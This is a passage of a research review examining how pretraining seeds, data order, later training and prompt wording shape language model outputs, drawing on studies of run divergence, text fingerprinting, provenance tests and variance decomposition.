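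A difference of 0.1 bits per byte between seeds is still about 14% of the entropy of the texts, which Kishino and colleagues estimate at about 0.71 bits per byte. They based this estimate on the lowest average loss among all the models. No model's average loss can be below the entropy, so the true value is probably somewhat lower.

The divergence adds up over a passage. The texts averaged 972 bytes, and at 0.1 bits per byte the total is about 97 bits, or 67 nats. Taken literally, this total means that a passage of that length written by one run would typically be about 2⁹⁷ (roughly 10²⁹) times as probable under that run as under another, so anyone who could compute both probabilities could tell which run wrote it. The divergence at each token is modest, though, averaging 0.28 nats at about four bytes per token. That is three times the divergence between a run that gives "he" a probability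 of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.6.

The figure of 97 bits depends on an approximation. Kishino and colleagues did not generate text from each run. They took 10,000 existing texts from the Pile and computed the logarithm of the probability that each model gave to each text. After subtracting the average differences between models and between texts, they estimated the divergence between two models as half the mean squared difference in these logarithms:

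KL(A, B) ≈ ½ × mean of (ln p_A(text) − ln p_B(text))²

By this formula, a divergence of 67 nats (97 bits) means the log probabilities that the two runs assign to the same text typically differ by about 12 nats, or 17 bits. The whole text contains about 690 bits at the estimated entropy. The formula is most accurate for models whose predictions are very close. It can still work over a long passage if the total comes from many small, unrelated differences in the predictions for individual tokens, but it is less reliable if one run is better at whole topics. The 97 bits is therefore a rough estimate.

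Kishino and colleagues also excluded the cases in which runs were most likely to differ: seeds 3 and 4, which were much further from the other runs, and 300 texts whose probabilities jumped about during training. The worst of these texts was a meaningless string of repeated symbols, a kind of input that the forum contributor had also excluded when predicting similar answers. The result therefore applies to runs that aren't outliers, on text resembling their training data, where the forum claim is most plausible.

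### Learning in the same order

Runs also resemble one another in how they reach their final predictions. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained a model of 124 million parameters five times, with a new initialisation and data order each time, and tracked the loss on each of a million tokens of unseen text. The loss on a single token often rises or falls suddenly, even while the average loss falls smoothly, and these changes tended to occur at similar points in every run. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

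The runs used different batches at any given step, so the documents in those batches cannot explain the changes that the runs shared. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. That is evidence against one strong form of path dependence, in which what a model happens to read early determines what it learns next. The curves still differed between runs, especially for rare tokens and for tokens that followed long contexts.

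After step 1,000, the per-token losses of any two runs had a correlation above 0.95. The correlation is this high partly because some tokens are much harder to predict than others for every model. If the loss varied across tokens with a standard deviation of 3 bits, a correlation of 0.95 would still allow two runs to differ by about 1 bit on a typical token, with one run giving it about twice the probability that the other does.

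Comparisons between architectures confirm that correlation is a coarse measure of how similar two models are. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained Transformer, Mamba and RWKV models with six seeds each. From step 80 onwards, the correlation between the models' predictions was at least 0.93, both between seeds and between architectures. A similar correlation between two runs of one architecture therefore does not show that they are nearly the same model. These runs lasted only 4,000 steps, although the researchers found the same stages of learning in fully trained Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

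Much of the agreement between runs concerns simple properties of the text. Michaelov and colleagues predicted the models' log-probabilities from how common a word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. Together these explained up to 98% of the variation early in training. The share later fell, but stayed at half or more even for the largest models. The dataset seems to fix these broad patterns very firmly, so differences between seeds are more likely to lie in the remaining variation.

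### Initialisation and data order separately

Most of these comparisons change the initialisation and the data order together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated the two in models with 300 million parameters, trained on 200 million tokens. Across five models per condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

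Either factor alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together. If their effects were independent and added up, we would expect about 0.0105 for the combination. Five runs are too few to rule that out, since a standard deviation estimated from so few has a margin of error of about a third. But the researchers note that earlier work also found that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation in a model's final loss. On this view, whether two runs start to differ matters more than what makes them differ.

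The researchers also averaged the predictions of several runs (ensembling). If the runs made identical predictions, the average would be no better than any one of them, so a gain from ensembling shows that their predictions differ even though their losses are nearly equal. Varying only the data order or only the initialisation produced most of the gain from varying both, and varying the data order helped more.

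*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* also pointed to a slightly larger effect of data order, though with a very different measure and only three runs for each factor. The researchers estimated how far each sampled training passage moved the weights towards their final values. They then sorted the passages into 26 subjects and tracked which subjects were most common among the 5% that helped most and the 5% that helped least.

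Healthy runs of the same size had similar patterns, but at 410 million parameters the failed run with seed 3 had a clearly different one. These results suggest that healthy runs learn from the same kinds of text at similar stages of training. However, the results are about how the weights move, so two runs could learn from science articles at the same stage and still answer science questions differently.

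### Larger models

The PolyPythias are tiny compared with current models, and larger models could be more or less consistent. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy on standard benchmarks varied greatly between runs, and it still varied substantially when the runs shared a data order and differed only in initialisation. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, were relatively stable, as was perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is calculated from the average loss.

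This result is consistent with the finding that larger models converge more, because that finding concerns average predictions on ordinary text, and here too the measure closest to the training loss was stable. But runs that agree more closely on ordinary text can still score differently on particular tests. The researchers warn that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

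*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tested the effect of a preliminary stage of training on synthetic data by training 3-billion-parameter models with and without it for each of three seeds. For every category of practical task, the effect had the same direction in all three seeds. The researchers consider this consistent with their use of large batches, which should reduce the randomness of each step. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so with only one seed they could have concluded either that the extra stage harmed the model's grammar or that it helped.

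In 2024, Madaan and colleagues did repeated runs at a larger size, training ten models with 7 billion parameters and the Llama 2 design on 210 billion tokens each. They analysed 21 checkpoints per run but, according to van der Wal and colleagues, had not released them by 2025, so outside researchers could not compare the runs' predictions token by token.

The compute required is the main obstacle to more work of this kind. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines separate measures of the variation due to initialisation and data order, but describes them as needing too much compute to estimate for large models. It instead proposes measuring how much a score fluctuates across the last few checkpoints of a single run. This takes far less compute and helps show whether a small difference between two models is meaningful. But it cannot detect a lasting difference between seeds, because two runs could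 settle on different answers and each remain stable.

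## Whether a run can be recognised from the text it writes

A classifier (a program that learns to sort texts into categories) can test whether runs that differ only in their seed write differently. If the dataset and the prompt fixed the distribution of a model's output, no classifier could identify which run wrote a continuation more accurately than chance, which is 33.3% for three runs with equally many texts from each. A reliably higher accuracy therefore shows that the runs' outputs are distributed differently. An accuracy near chance is less conclusive, because a better classifier might find a difference that this one missed.

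### From six developers to three seeds

One research team carried out this test in 2025, removing the differences between the models step by step. The team prompted each model with 50 characters of text from web pages and sampled the continuation from the model's probabilities without lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. It then trained two classifiers on up to a million texts per model. The simpler one uses only how often each token occurs in a text. The other is a transformer, so it can also learn from word order, phrases and layout.

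| Models compared | Chance | Word frequencies only | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public models with about 7 billion parameters | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
| Three sizes (0.5, 1 and 3 billion), same data | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Three learning rates at 1 billion | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Three seeds at 1 billion | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Three initialisations at 1 billion, same data order | 33.3% | 38.0% | 39.9% |

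The six public models were easy to tell apart, and the team attributes this largely to their training data. Headings marked with "##" pointed to Mistral, bullet points to Qwen2 and the word "Category" to Pythia. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) provides more direct evidence of the data's influence. Its classifier, trained to distinguish documents from three web datasets, could often tell which of them a model had been trained on from the model's text alone.

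For the other comparisons, the team trained its own models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Accuracy fell a long way but stayed above chance, even when only the seed differed. The team calls the traces that distinguish the models' text natural fingerprints. The models trained from the three seeds performed nearly the same on standard tests, scoring 51.4% to 52.2% on HellaSwag and 61.7% to 63.4% on ARC Easy.

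The accuracy also sets a minimum for how far apart the runs are. A classifier that always answered "run 1" would be right a third of the time, and it can improve on this only where another run is more likely to have written the text. If d is the average total variation distance between two of the runs' distributions over texts, it follows that:

accuracy ≤ (1 + 2d) / 3

An accuracy of 46.1% therefore requires d to be at least 0.19. This means that, on average, one run in a pair writes some class of texts at least 19 percentage points more often than the other. The seed therefore makes some difference, but the class may consist of texts with slightly more of some common words, which few readers would care about.

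### Data order, longer training and fine-tuning

When only the data order varied, the word-frequency classifier did about as well as when the initialisation varied too. Data order therefore seems to cause most of the seed's effect on word frequencies. The team suggests that the effects of early updates may build up, or that models may be more sensitive to later updates, but its experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

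The team also trained models on a trillion tokens, ten times as many, and tested the transformer classifier at six points from 10 billion tokens onwards. The classifier became less accurate as the models trained for longer, whether the runs differed only in data order or only in initialisation. This supports the forum claim, since it suggests that more training on the same data makes runs more alike. Part of the decline may come from the learning rate, which developers usually reduce during training, so the most recent batches change the weights less. The team still doubts that developers could eliminate the fingerprints in practice.

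Some of the difference survives a short period of fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned its 1-billion-parameter models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example answers. The transformer classifier was right 40.8% of the time when the models differed only in pretraining, and 40.3% of the time when they differed only in the order of the fine-tuning examples. Because the two effects are about the same size, a developer can't assume that a difference in how two fine-tuned models write came from pretraining.

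### Why the difference is mostly in word frequencies

The transformer classifier beats the word-frequency classifier by only 1.6 points for the three seeds, compared with 10 points for different learning rates and almost 36 points for the six public models. Most of what the transformer could detect about the seed was therefore in the word counts rather than the word order.

Given enough text, small differences in word counts can identify a run with near certainty, even when the runs are interchangeable for most purposes. Suppose that each of 150 words makes up 0.1% of run A's text, and that run B uses half of them 10% more often and the other half 10% less often. In a 200-word passage, each of these words would occur 0.2 times on average if the passage came from run A, and 0.18 or 0.22 times if it came from run B. No reader would notice the difference, but an ideal classifier that combined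 all 150 counts would identify the right run about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten passages from the same run, it would be right about 80% of the time, and with a hundred, more than 99%.

The team thinks such differences are unlikely to cause significant practical problems. That seems right for someone who wants a summary or a news story, but word counts are a poor way to detect differences between seeds that depend on the prompt. Suppose run A recommends one drug for asthma and another for hay fever, and run B does the reverse. Over many prompts, both runs could mention each drug equally often, so their word counts would match even though one run gives bad advice. A transformer classifier could learn this difference, but only if enough of its training texts were about those drugs. The 46.1% accuracy shows that the seed affects the text, but not whether it affects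 more than harmless habits of wording.

### Text that reveals the order of training

A classifier has to learn each run's patterns from samples. Comparing the probabilities the models assign to a text is a much more sensitive test, as Kishino and colleagues' estimate suggested.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces tests of this kind to help developers prove that someone else's model or text comes from their own model. The tests rely on language models retaining text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model should not favour passages from late in a particular run. A reliable correlation with the run's data order is therefore evidence that the model comes from that run. The forum contributor had allowed that obscure facts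 might show a similar effect.

The most direct test measured the correlation between the probability a model assigned to each passage from its training data and when that passage had appeared in training. For models of about 7 billion parameters, the correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, order accounts for about 1% of the variation in probability between passages, and at 0.01 it accounts for about 0.01%.

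The test can detect such a weak effect because it can use a very large number of passages. A correlation measured on n passages varies by chance by about 1/√n. A true correlation of 0.01 is therefore about the same size as the chance variation on 10,000 passages, but ten times larger than it on a million. The test was sensitive enough to suggest that a public Pythia model was trained on a different version of the Pile than its developers documented.

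The correlation also survived fine-tuning. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that other developers had made from Pythia and OLMo, another open family. In all but six cases the p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the two models were unrelated.)

Detecting the training order from generated text alone is harder. In one method, the researchers searched the training data for eight-token sequences that also occurred in the text, and checked whether the matches were more common in later batches. They say this takes several hundred thousand tokens of text, but their results for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters suggest it takes more. The median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens, which is no evidence, and fell to 0.025 only with 1.28 million. After the model had trained on another 43,000 batches, even 19 million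 tokens of its text were not enough to detect the order of the earlier batches.

A second method needs far less text but more computation. The researchers repeated training from a late checkpoint with the remaining data reshuffled, then compared the probabilities that the original and retrained models gave to the text. With tiny models trained on children's stories, reshuffling the last 2% of the data was enough to recognise the original model from 320 tokens, with a p-value below 0.001.

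A similar comparison on larger models used three public versions of OLMo 2 at each of two sizes. The versions differed in the order of the same 50 billion tokens at the end of pretraining, about 1% of the total. With 640 tokens of text from one version, the median p-value was about 0.006 at 1 billion parameters and 0.001 at 7 billion. These p-values are approximate and varied widely between trials, because each test had only two other versions for comparison. Still, a few hundred words were often enough to distinguish versions trained on different shuffles of the last 1% of the data. Runs that differ from the start would presumably be easier to tell apart.

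### Preferences that exist before training

Initialisation can also leave a trace. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a transformer favours certain tokens before any training, and that the seed determines which ones. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause.

Li and colleagues gave a small untrained model 2,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded which next token it scored highest each time. One token scored highest 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a purely random draw from the vocabulary of about 50,000. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion parameters, one token scored highest for 6.35% of long sequences under one seed, and a different token did so for 10.2% under another. The effect depends heavily on the model's design. In a small Llama-style model, the most frequent top-scoring token accounted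 for less than 0.1% of results and changed with the length of the input.

The preference begins in the MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each token's representation separately. Their activation function lets positive numbers through and reduces most negative numbers to nearly zero, so its outputs are positive on average, whatever the input. The random weights that follow turn this average into a direction that is shared across inputs and depends on the seed. Li and colleagues measured the effect by cosine similarity, which is 1 for representations that point the same way and 0 for representations at right angles. In a simplified model, the similarity between two unrelated inputs rises from about 0 to 1/π, or about 0.32, after the first MLP.

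Attention, which combines information from different tokens, then strengthens the effect. In an untrained model it roughly averages the representations of the tokens so far. The shared part survives the averaging, while the parts specific to each token largely cancel out. After the first simplified MLP, the shared part makes up 1/π of the squared length of each representation. Averaging over T tokens therefore gives:

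similarity = 1 / (1 + (π − 1)/T) = T / (T + π − 1)

For 128 tokens this value is 0.98, but replacing attention with a second MLP would give only 0.49. The model scores each possible next token by how well its vector matches the final representation. Because the representations of all inputs point in similar directions, the same few tokens repeatedly score highest. In about 76 of 100 untrained models, the token that best matched the shared direction was also the one that most often scored highest.

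Training removes nearly all of this preference. Tong and colleagues compared a model's responses to random inputs before and after training and found a correlation of about 0.006. Their test uses Kendall rank correlation, so a value of this size would mean that the two versions of the model put a pair of inputs in the same order 50.3% of the time instead of 50%. But the correlation levelled off above the random baseline.

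To detect this remnant, the test gives two models the same random inputs and selects the output units that respond most strongly on average in both. For each unit, it measures the correlation between the two models' rankings of the inputs. If the correlations are higher than random numbers would produce, with a p-value below 0.01, the test classifies the models as sharing an origin.

Li and colleagues trained four 12-layer models from different seeds on the same roughly 10 billion tokens in the same order. The test linked each trained model to its own initialisation, with p-values between 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.003. It found no link in four comparisons between a trained model and another seed's initialisation, where the lowest p-value was 0.035. The test was correct in all eight cases, but eight is a small sample, and current models train on far more text.

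In the larger tests, the related models had inherited weights that were already trained, so the results don't show that a trace of the original random weights survives pretraining at full scale. Li and colleagues also linked Llama-2-7B to five models that developers had made from it, one of which was trained on another 500 billion tokens. Tong and colleagues reported nearly perfect results on a benchmark of 58 models and 696 pairs.

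The test also provides little evidence about ordinary writing. Its inputs are random vectors unlike any training text. The loss does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on such inputs, and the forum prediction did not cover them. The stronger results depend on the model's internal values, which readers of its text cannot see. When Tong and colleagues used the output token scores instead, the p-values for the four matching pairs were between 0.001 and 0.007, much closer to the threshold. Neither group tested whether the early preferences cause the differences in word frequency between runs with different initialisations.

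### How much the runs have in common

A test of the most likely next tokens shows that these traces are small compared with the effect of the dataset. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 32 public models 250 prompts on subjects such as geography, history and code, and listed the 20 tokens that each model ranked highest near its final layer. It compared two models by dividing the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list.

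Pythia models of different sizes, trained separately on identical data, scored 0.48, or about 13 shared tokens out of 20. Models with no known relationship scored 0.22, or about seven shared tokens. Some fine-tuned models scored 0.39 against the models they came from, so they were less alike than the separately trained Pythia models. The 0.48 score comes from only three pairs, but Wu and colleagues found similarly high scores for models that other organisations had trained on the Pile, including some with a different architecture.

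Pythia models that had seen the Pile in the same order had an average score of 0.46, as did models that had seen it in different orders, so by this measure the data order had no detectable effect. However, the score does not reflect how probable each of the 20 listed tokens is, so two runs could use a word at quite different rates and still have identical lists.

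## How much of the output the prompt accounts for

The seed measurably affects what a model writes, but the forum claim is that most of the difference in output comes from the prompt. Testing this requires measuring the effects of the prompt and the model on the same scale. A common method is to score many outputs and calculate what share of the variance in the scores comes from each factor.

### Dividing the variance

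Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, treat each score as a sum of five terms:

score = mean + model + prompt + interaction + sampling noise

An invented example shows what the terms mean. Two models each respond twice to each of two prompts, and every response gets a score for originality.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
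|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.3, 2.7 | 2.9, 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Model B | 2.5, 2.9 | 3.5, 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Average | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The mean is 3.0. Model B averages 0.2 above it and model A 0.2 below, so the model term is ±0.2. The prompt term is ±0.4. Adding these two effects to the mean gives 3.6 for model B on prompt 2. Its actual average is 3.7, because prompt 2 raises model B's scores more than model A's. The extra 0.1 is the interaction. Each response lies 0.2 above or below the average for its model and prompt, which is the sampling noise.

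Squaring the terms gives variances of 0.04 for the model, 0.16 for the prompt, 0.01 for the interaction and 0.04 for sampling noise. They add up to 0.25, the variance of all eight scores. The prompt therefore accounts for 64% of the variance, the model for 16%, the interaction for 4% and sampling noise for 16%. Real studies usually estimate these variances with a statistical model, but the idea is the same.

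Separating the interaction from the noise requires more than one response per model and prompt. Haase and colleagues point out that most studies of prompting draw a single output for each prompt, so some of the prompt effects those studies report may be due to chance. If the rows of the table were pretraining runs that differed only in their seed, the model term would measure the average effect of the seed, and the interaction term would measure how the seed's effect varies with the prompt.

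### Twelve models and ten prompts

Haase and colleagues gave twelve models ten prompts, 100 times each, that all asked for original uses for a plastic bottle, a standard kind of creativity test. One prompt was a plain baseline. Five used common prompting strategies, such as giving an example, warning against generic ideas, or telling the model that it was the most creative person on the planet. The other four made minor changes to the baseline's phrasing, formatting rules, order of information, or spelling. An automated system rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings within each response and counted the ideas.

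| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Sampling noise | 11% | 34% |

The prompt's share was about nine times as large for originality as for the number of ideas, although both measures came from the same responses. Several prompts encouraged originality, but none specified how many ideas to give. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 averaged more than 150 ideas per response, and Gemini 3 Pro about 14. Requesting exactly ten ideas would presumably have removed most of this difference.

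A few prompts account for most of the 36%. Originality rose when the prompt described a creative persona, suggested thinking across different fields or warned against generic ideas. Giving an example or requesting step-by-step thinking made no significant difference, and the four minor changes scored about the same as the baseline. The choice of prompt also affected some models' rankings more than others. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the twelve models on the persona prompt but fell as low as eleventh on others, while Gemini 3 Pro came first or second on all ten.

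### Which prompts, and which models

The margin of error on the 36% is narrow, from 35.8% to 37.1%, but Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling the responses to the same ten prompts, so it does not reflect the choice of prompts. Different prompts could give a different share for the same models. If the ten prompts had covered unrelated subjects, and this had made the variance between them ten times as large with everything else unchanged, the prompt's share would have been 85%. If the prompts had all been minor rewordings of one another, with a tenth of the original variance, it would have been about 5%.

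The prompt accounts for a large share of the variance when a test contains quite different problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) compared the variation between problems in a programming test with the variation between repeated attempts at the same problem. The choice of problem accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance, depending on the model.

Whether the prompt mostly determines the output therefore depends on the set of prompts being compared. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate the writing of language learners, suggests including only prompts that the researcher would accept as equally good versions of the same request. A paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different measuring instrument. By this standard, a warning against generic ideas changes the task, and so does replacing a news headline with the title of a meta-analysis.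 The forum claim is very plausible for prompts that request different kinds of text, but much less obvious for prompts that request the same thing in different words.

The model's shares of 41% and 51% are not estimates of path dependence, because the twelve models came from eight developers and differed in architecture, training data, later training and default sampling settings. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes. Later training alone may have a large effect. The version of Qwen 3 235B that reasons before it responds gave 30 ideas on average, and the version that doesn't gave 48. The seed's share would presumably be much smaller, but this study can't show how much smaller.

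### Changes of wording

In 2023, Sclar and others reported that prompt formatting choices such as spacing and separators could change a model's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. More recent studies compare the effect of wording with other sources of variation, and their figures differ widely.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered test questions in ways that should not change the right answer. They added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks and personas, and paraphrased the questions. For each model, they divided the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tested each version only once, so these shares include any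 sampling noise and are upper limits on the effect of wording.

The effect on accuracy depended on the kind of change. On multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to individual words, such as typos or odd spacing, lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points on average, depending on the model. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points but no other model's by more than 1.2. Adding characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by almost 22 points and GPT-5's by less than one. A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

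Wording can account for much of the variance even when it has no effect on accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in 20 different wordings and gets each question wrong in exactly one of them, with the errors spread evenly across the wordings. Its accuracy is 95% for every wording, and no question is harder than any other, so wording accounts for all of the variance. Something similar may happen on tests that have become easy for current models. This is how Romanou and colleagues explain their result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, where wording accounted for more than half of the variance.

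*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variance on the same test to wording and about 80% to the questions. Accuracy varied only between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings. The results differ partly because Messing breaks down the variance of the average score, whereas Romanou and colleagues break down the variance of individual answers. Averaging over 200 questions and four wordings divides the variance between questions by 200, the variance between wordings by 4, and the variance specific to each combination of the two by 800, so wording effects specific to single questions almost disappear. Romanou and colleagues also put typos in the questions, which Messing left unchanged.

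The two results are therefore compatible. Wording can have little effect on a model's average score but a large effect on whether it gets a particular question right. The measure based on individual answers is more relevant to path dependence, because averages also hide interactions between seed and prompt.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and tested 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, including three Pythia models. For each combination, Liu and Chu recorded the raw score, not the probability, that the model gave to the correct next token. The template explained more of the variance in this score than the question did in every model except two versions of GPT-2. However, adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a template could have a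 large effect on the raw scores without affecting the output.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid rules for extracting and matching answers. With such rules, one model's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, but when another language model judged the answers, the range was 17 percentage points. Rigid rules can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, which makes them a poor test of knowledge. But a change of format is still a change in the output, and the forum contributor's informal test was largely about format.

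Wording can also hide differences between models. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) gave 12 models ten survey questions about values, such as trust in other people and the importance of God. It repeated one prompt ten times to measure sampling noise, and used 30 versions with different tones and descriptions of the respondent to measure the effect of wording. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the spread from noise and wording together was larger than the spread between the models' average answers. The combined figure is the noise spread plus the wording spread, which probably overstates the total because independent sources of variation partly cancel out.

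If prompt wording can obscure differences between models from separate developers, it could easily obscure differences between seeds. Giving every run the same prompts avoids this problem. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing models on the same questions for a similar reason. It also notes that repeating training with new seeds does not show how much a result depends on the choice of test questions.

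### Before and after later training

The forum claim is about pretrained (base) models, but many of these studies used models that developers had trained further. This further training affects both how much the responses to a single prompt vary and how much a prompt can change them.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the variation with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is calculated from the average entropy per token:

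branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

Later training typically reduced the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its value in the base model. At the start of a response, the reduction could reach tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. In Llama models, later training affected the branching factor more than the model's size, its generation or the amount of information in the prompt did. Inserting occasional words from a small fine-tuned model, mostly near the start of a response, produced part of this reduction in a large base model without retraining it. This suggests that the base model could already produce the narrower style.

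Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked output diversity through the training stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. Two versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, kept 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity. Versions trained only by reinforcement learning kept 93% on average. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a programming test.

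Later training that reduces sampling noise may not increase the prompt's share of the variance, because it can also reduce the differences between prompts. Suppose the prompt and the noise each contribute a variance of 1, so the prompt's share is 50%. If training cuts only the noise variance to a third, the share rises to 75%, but if it cuts both variances to a third, the share stays at 50%. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity both within and between prompts, so the share could move in either direction.

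Later training preserves the influence of some kinds of prompt better than others. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on 22 tasks with many valid answers. They generated 100 outputs for each prompt and counted the different valid ones.

| Prompt | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | 5.8 | 11.7 |
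| Task description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 |

With only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' outputs were valid, compared with over 70% for the tuned models. Adding examples helped the base models much more than the tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the models could use examples to adapt to something new, such as a particular person's opinions. The tuned models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and significantly more accurate in only seven. This may be because tuning gives a model strong expectations that the evidence in a prompt cannot easily override.

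In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned three models to favour one side of a question of values, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested them repeatedly during the process. At first, the models could answer from either side when instructed to, but as fine-tuning continued, instructions to take the opposing side worked less and less often. In most of these failures, the models also could not identify which answer matched the requested view. Training them just to identify it restored much of their ability to answer from the opposing side. The fine-tuning was deliberately one-sided, so ordinary later training probably has a weaker effect.

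Later training seems to widen the range of outputs that a plain instruction can select, but narrow the range that examples or a request for an unfavoured view can select. It doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that instruction-tuned models were often more sensitive to rewording than their base models, and that Llama-3-8B was more sensitive on every dataset tested. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), reviewing earlier research, concludes that instruction tuning raises average performance but leaves sensitivity to prompts largely unchanged. According to *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026), most existing comparisons involve different models, so they don't show what fine-tuning changes within a single model.

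### Seed, prompt and sample together

None of these studies repeated pretraining, so their results cannot show how much of the output the seed accounts for. No published study appears to vary the pretraining seed, the prompt and the sample together, although the public runs from van der Wal and colleagues would make one possible.

The nearest available evidence is in *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studied a temporary dip in accuracy during training. It used nine PolyPythias runs with 160 million parameters. Three had different seeds, three different data orders and three different initialisations. The researchers tested each run at the low point of the dip, using prompts in which a name occurs twice. Replacing the second occurrence with another name raised the right answer's raw score relative to the wrong answer's in all nine runs, by between 0.58 and 1.51.

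The edit accounts for 81% of the variance in these 18 published scores, the run for 14% and their interaction for 5%, calculated as in the invented example. There is no sampling noise, because the models generated no text. The prompt clearly matters more than the run here. But the researchers chose the edit to test a suspected cause of the dip, and the run would account for a larger share if the edit had a smaller effect. The scores are also averages over many test items, so runs could differ more on individual prompts than the scores show.

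## Skills that some runs acquire and others do not

Two runs can have similar average scores over many test items even when one has a skill that the other lacks altogether. Much of the early evidence of such differences comes from fine-tuning, because repeating it takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

### A hundred copies of one pretrained model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier that turns BERT's output into an answer.

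The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence that uses only its words. It fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

| Test sentences | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
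| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| An added phrase, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five kinds that defeat the word-overlap shortcut | 5% | 28% | 55% |

Guessing would have scored 50% on the HANS sentences. Even the best copies did only modestly better than that on swapped sentences, so the difference is between copies that always used the shortcut and copies that often avoided it. On passive sentences, the copies agreed with one another and were nearly always wrong. On ordinary pairs, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, and no one could have told from their scores how differently they would handle the swapped sentences.

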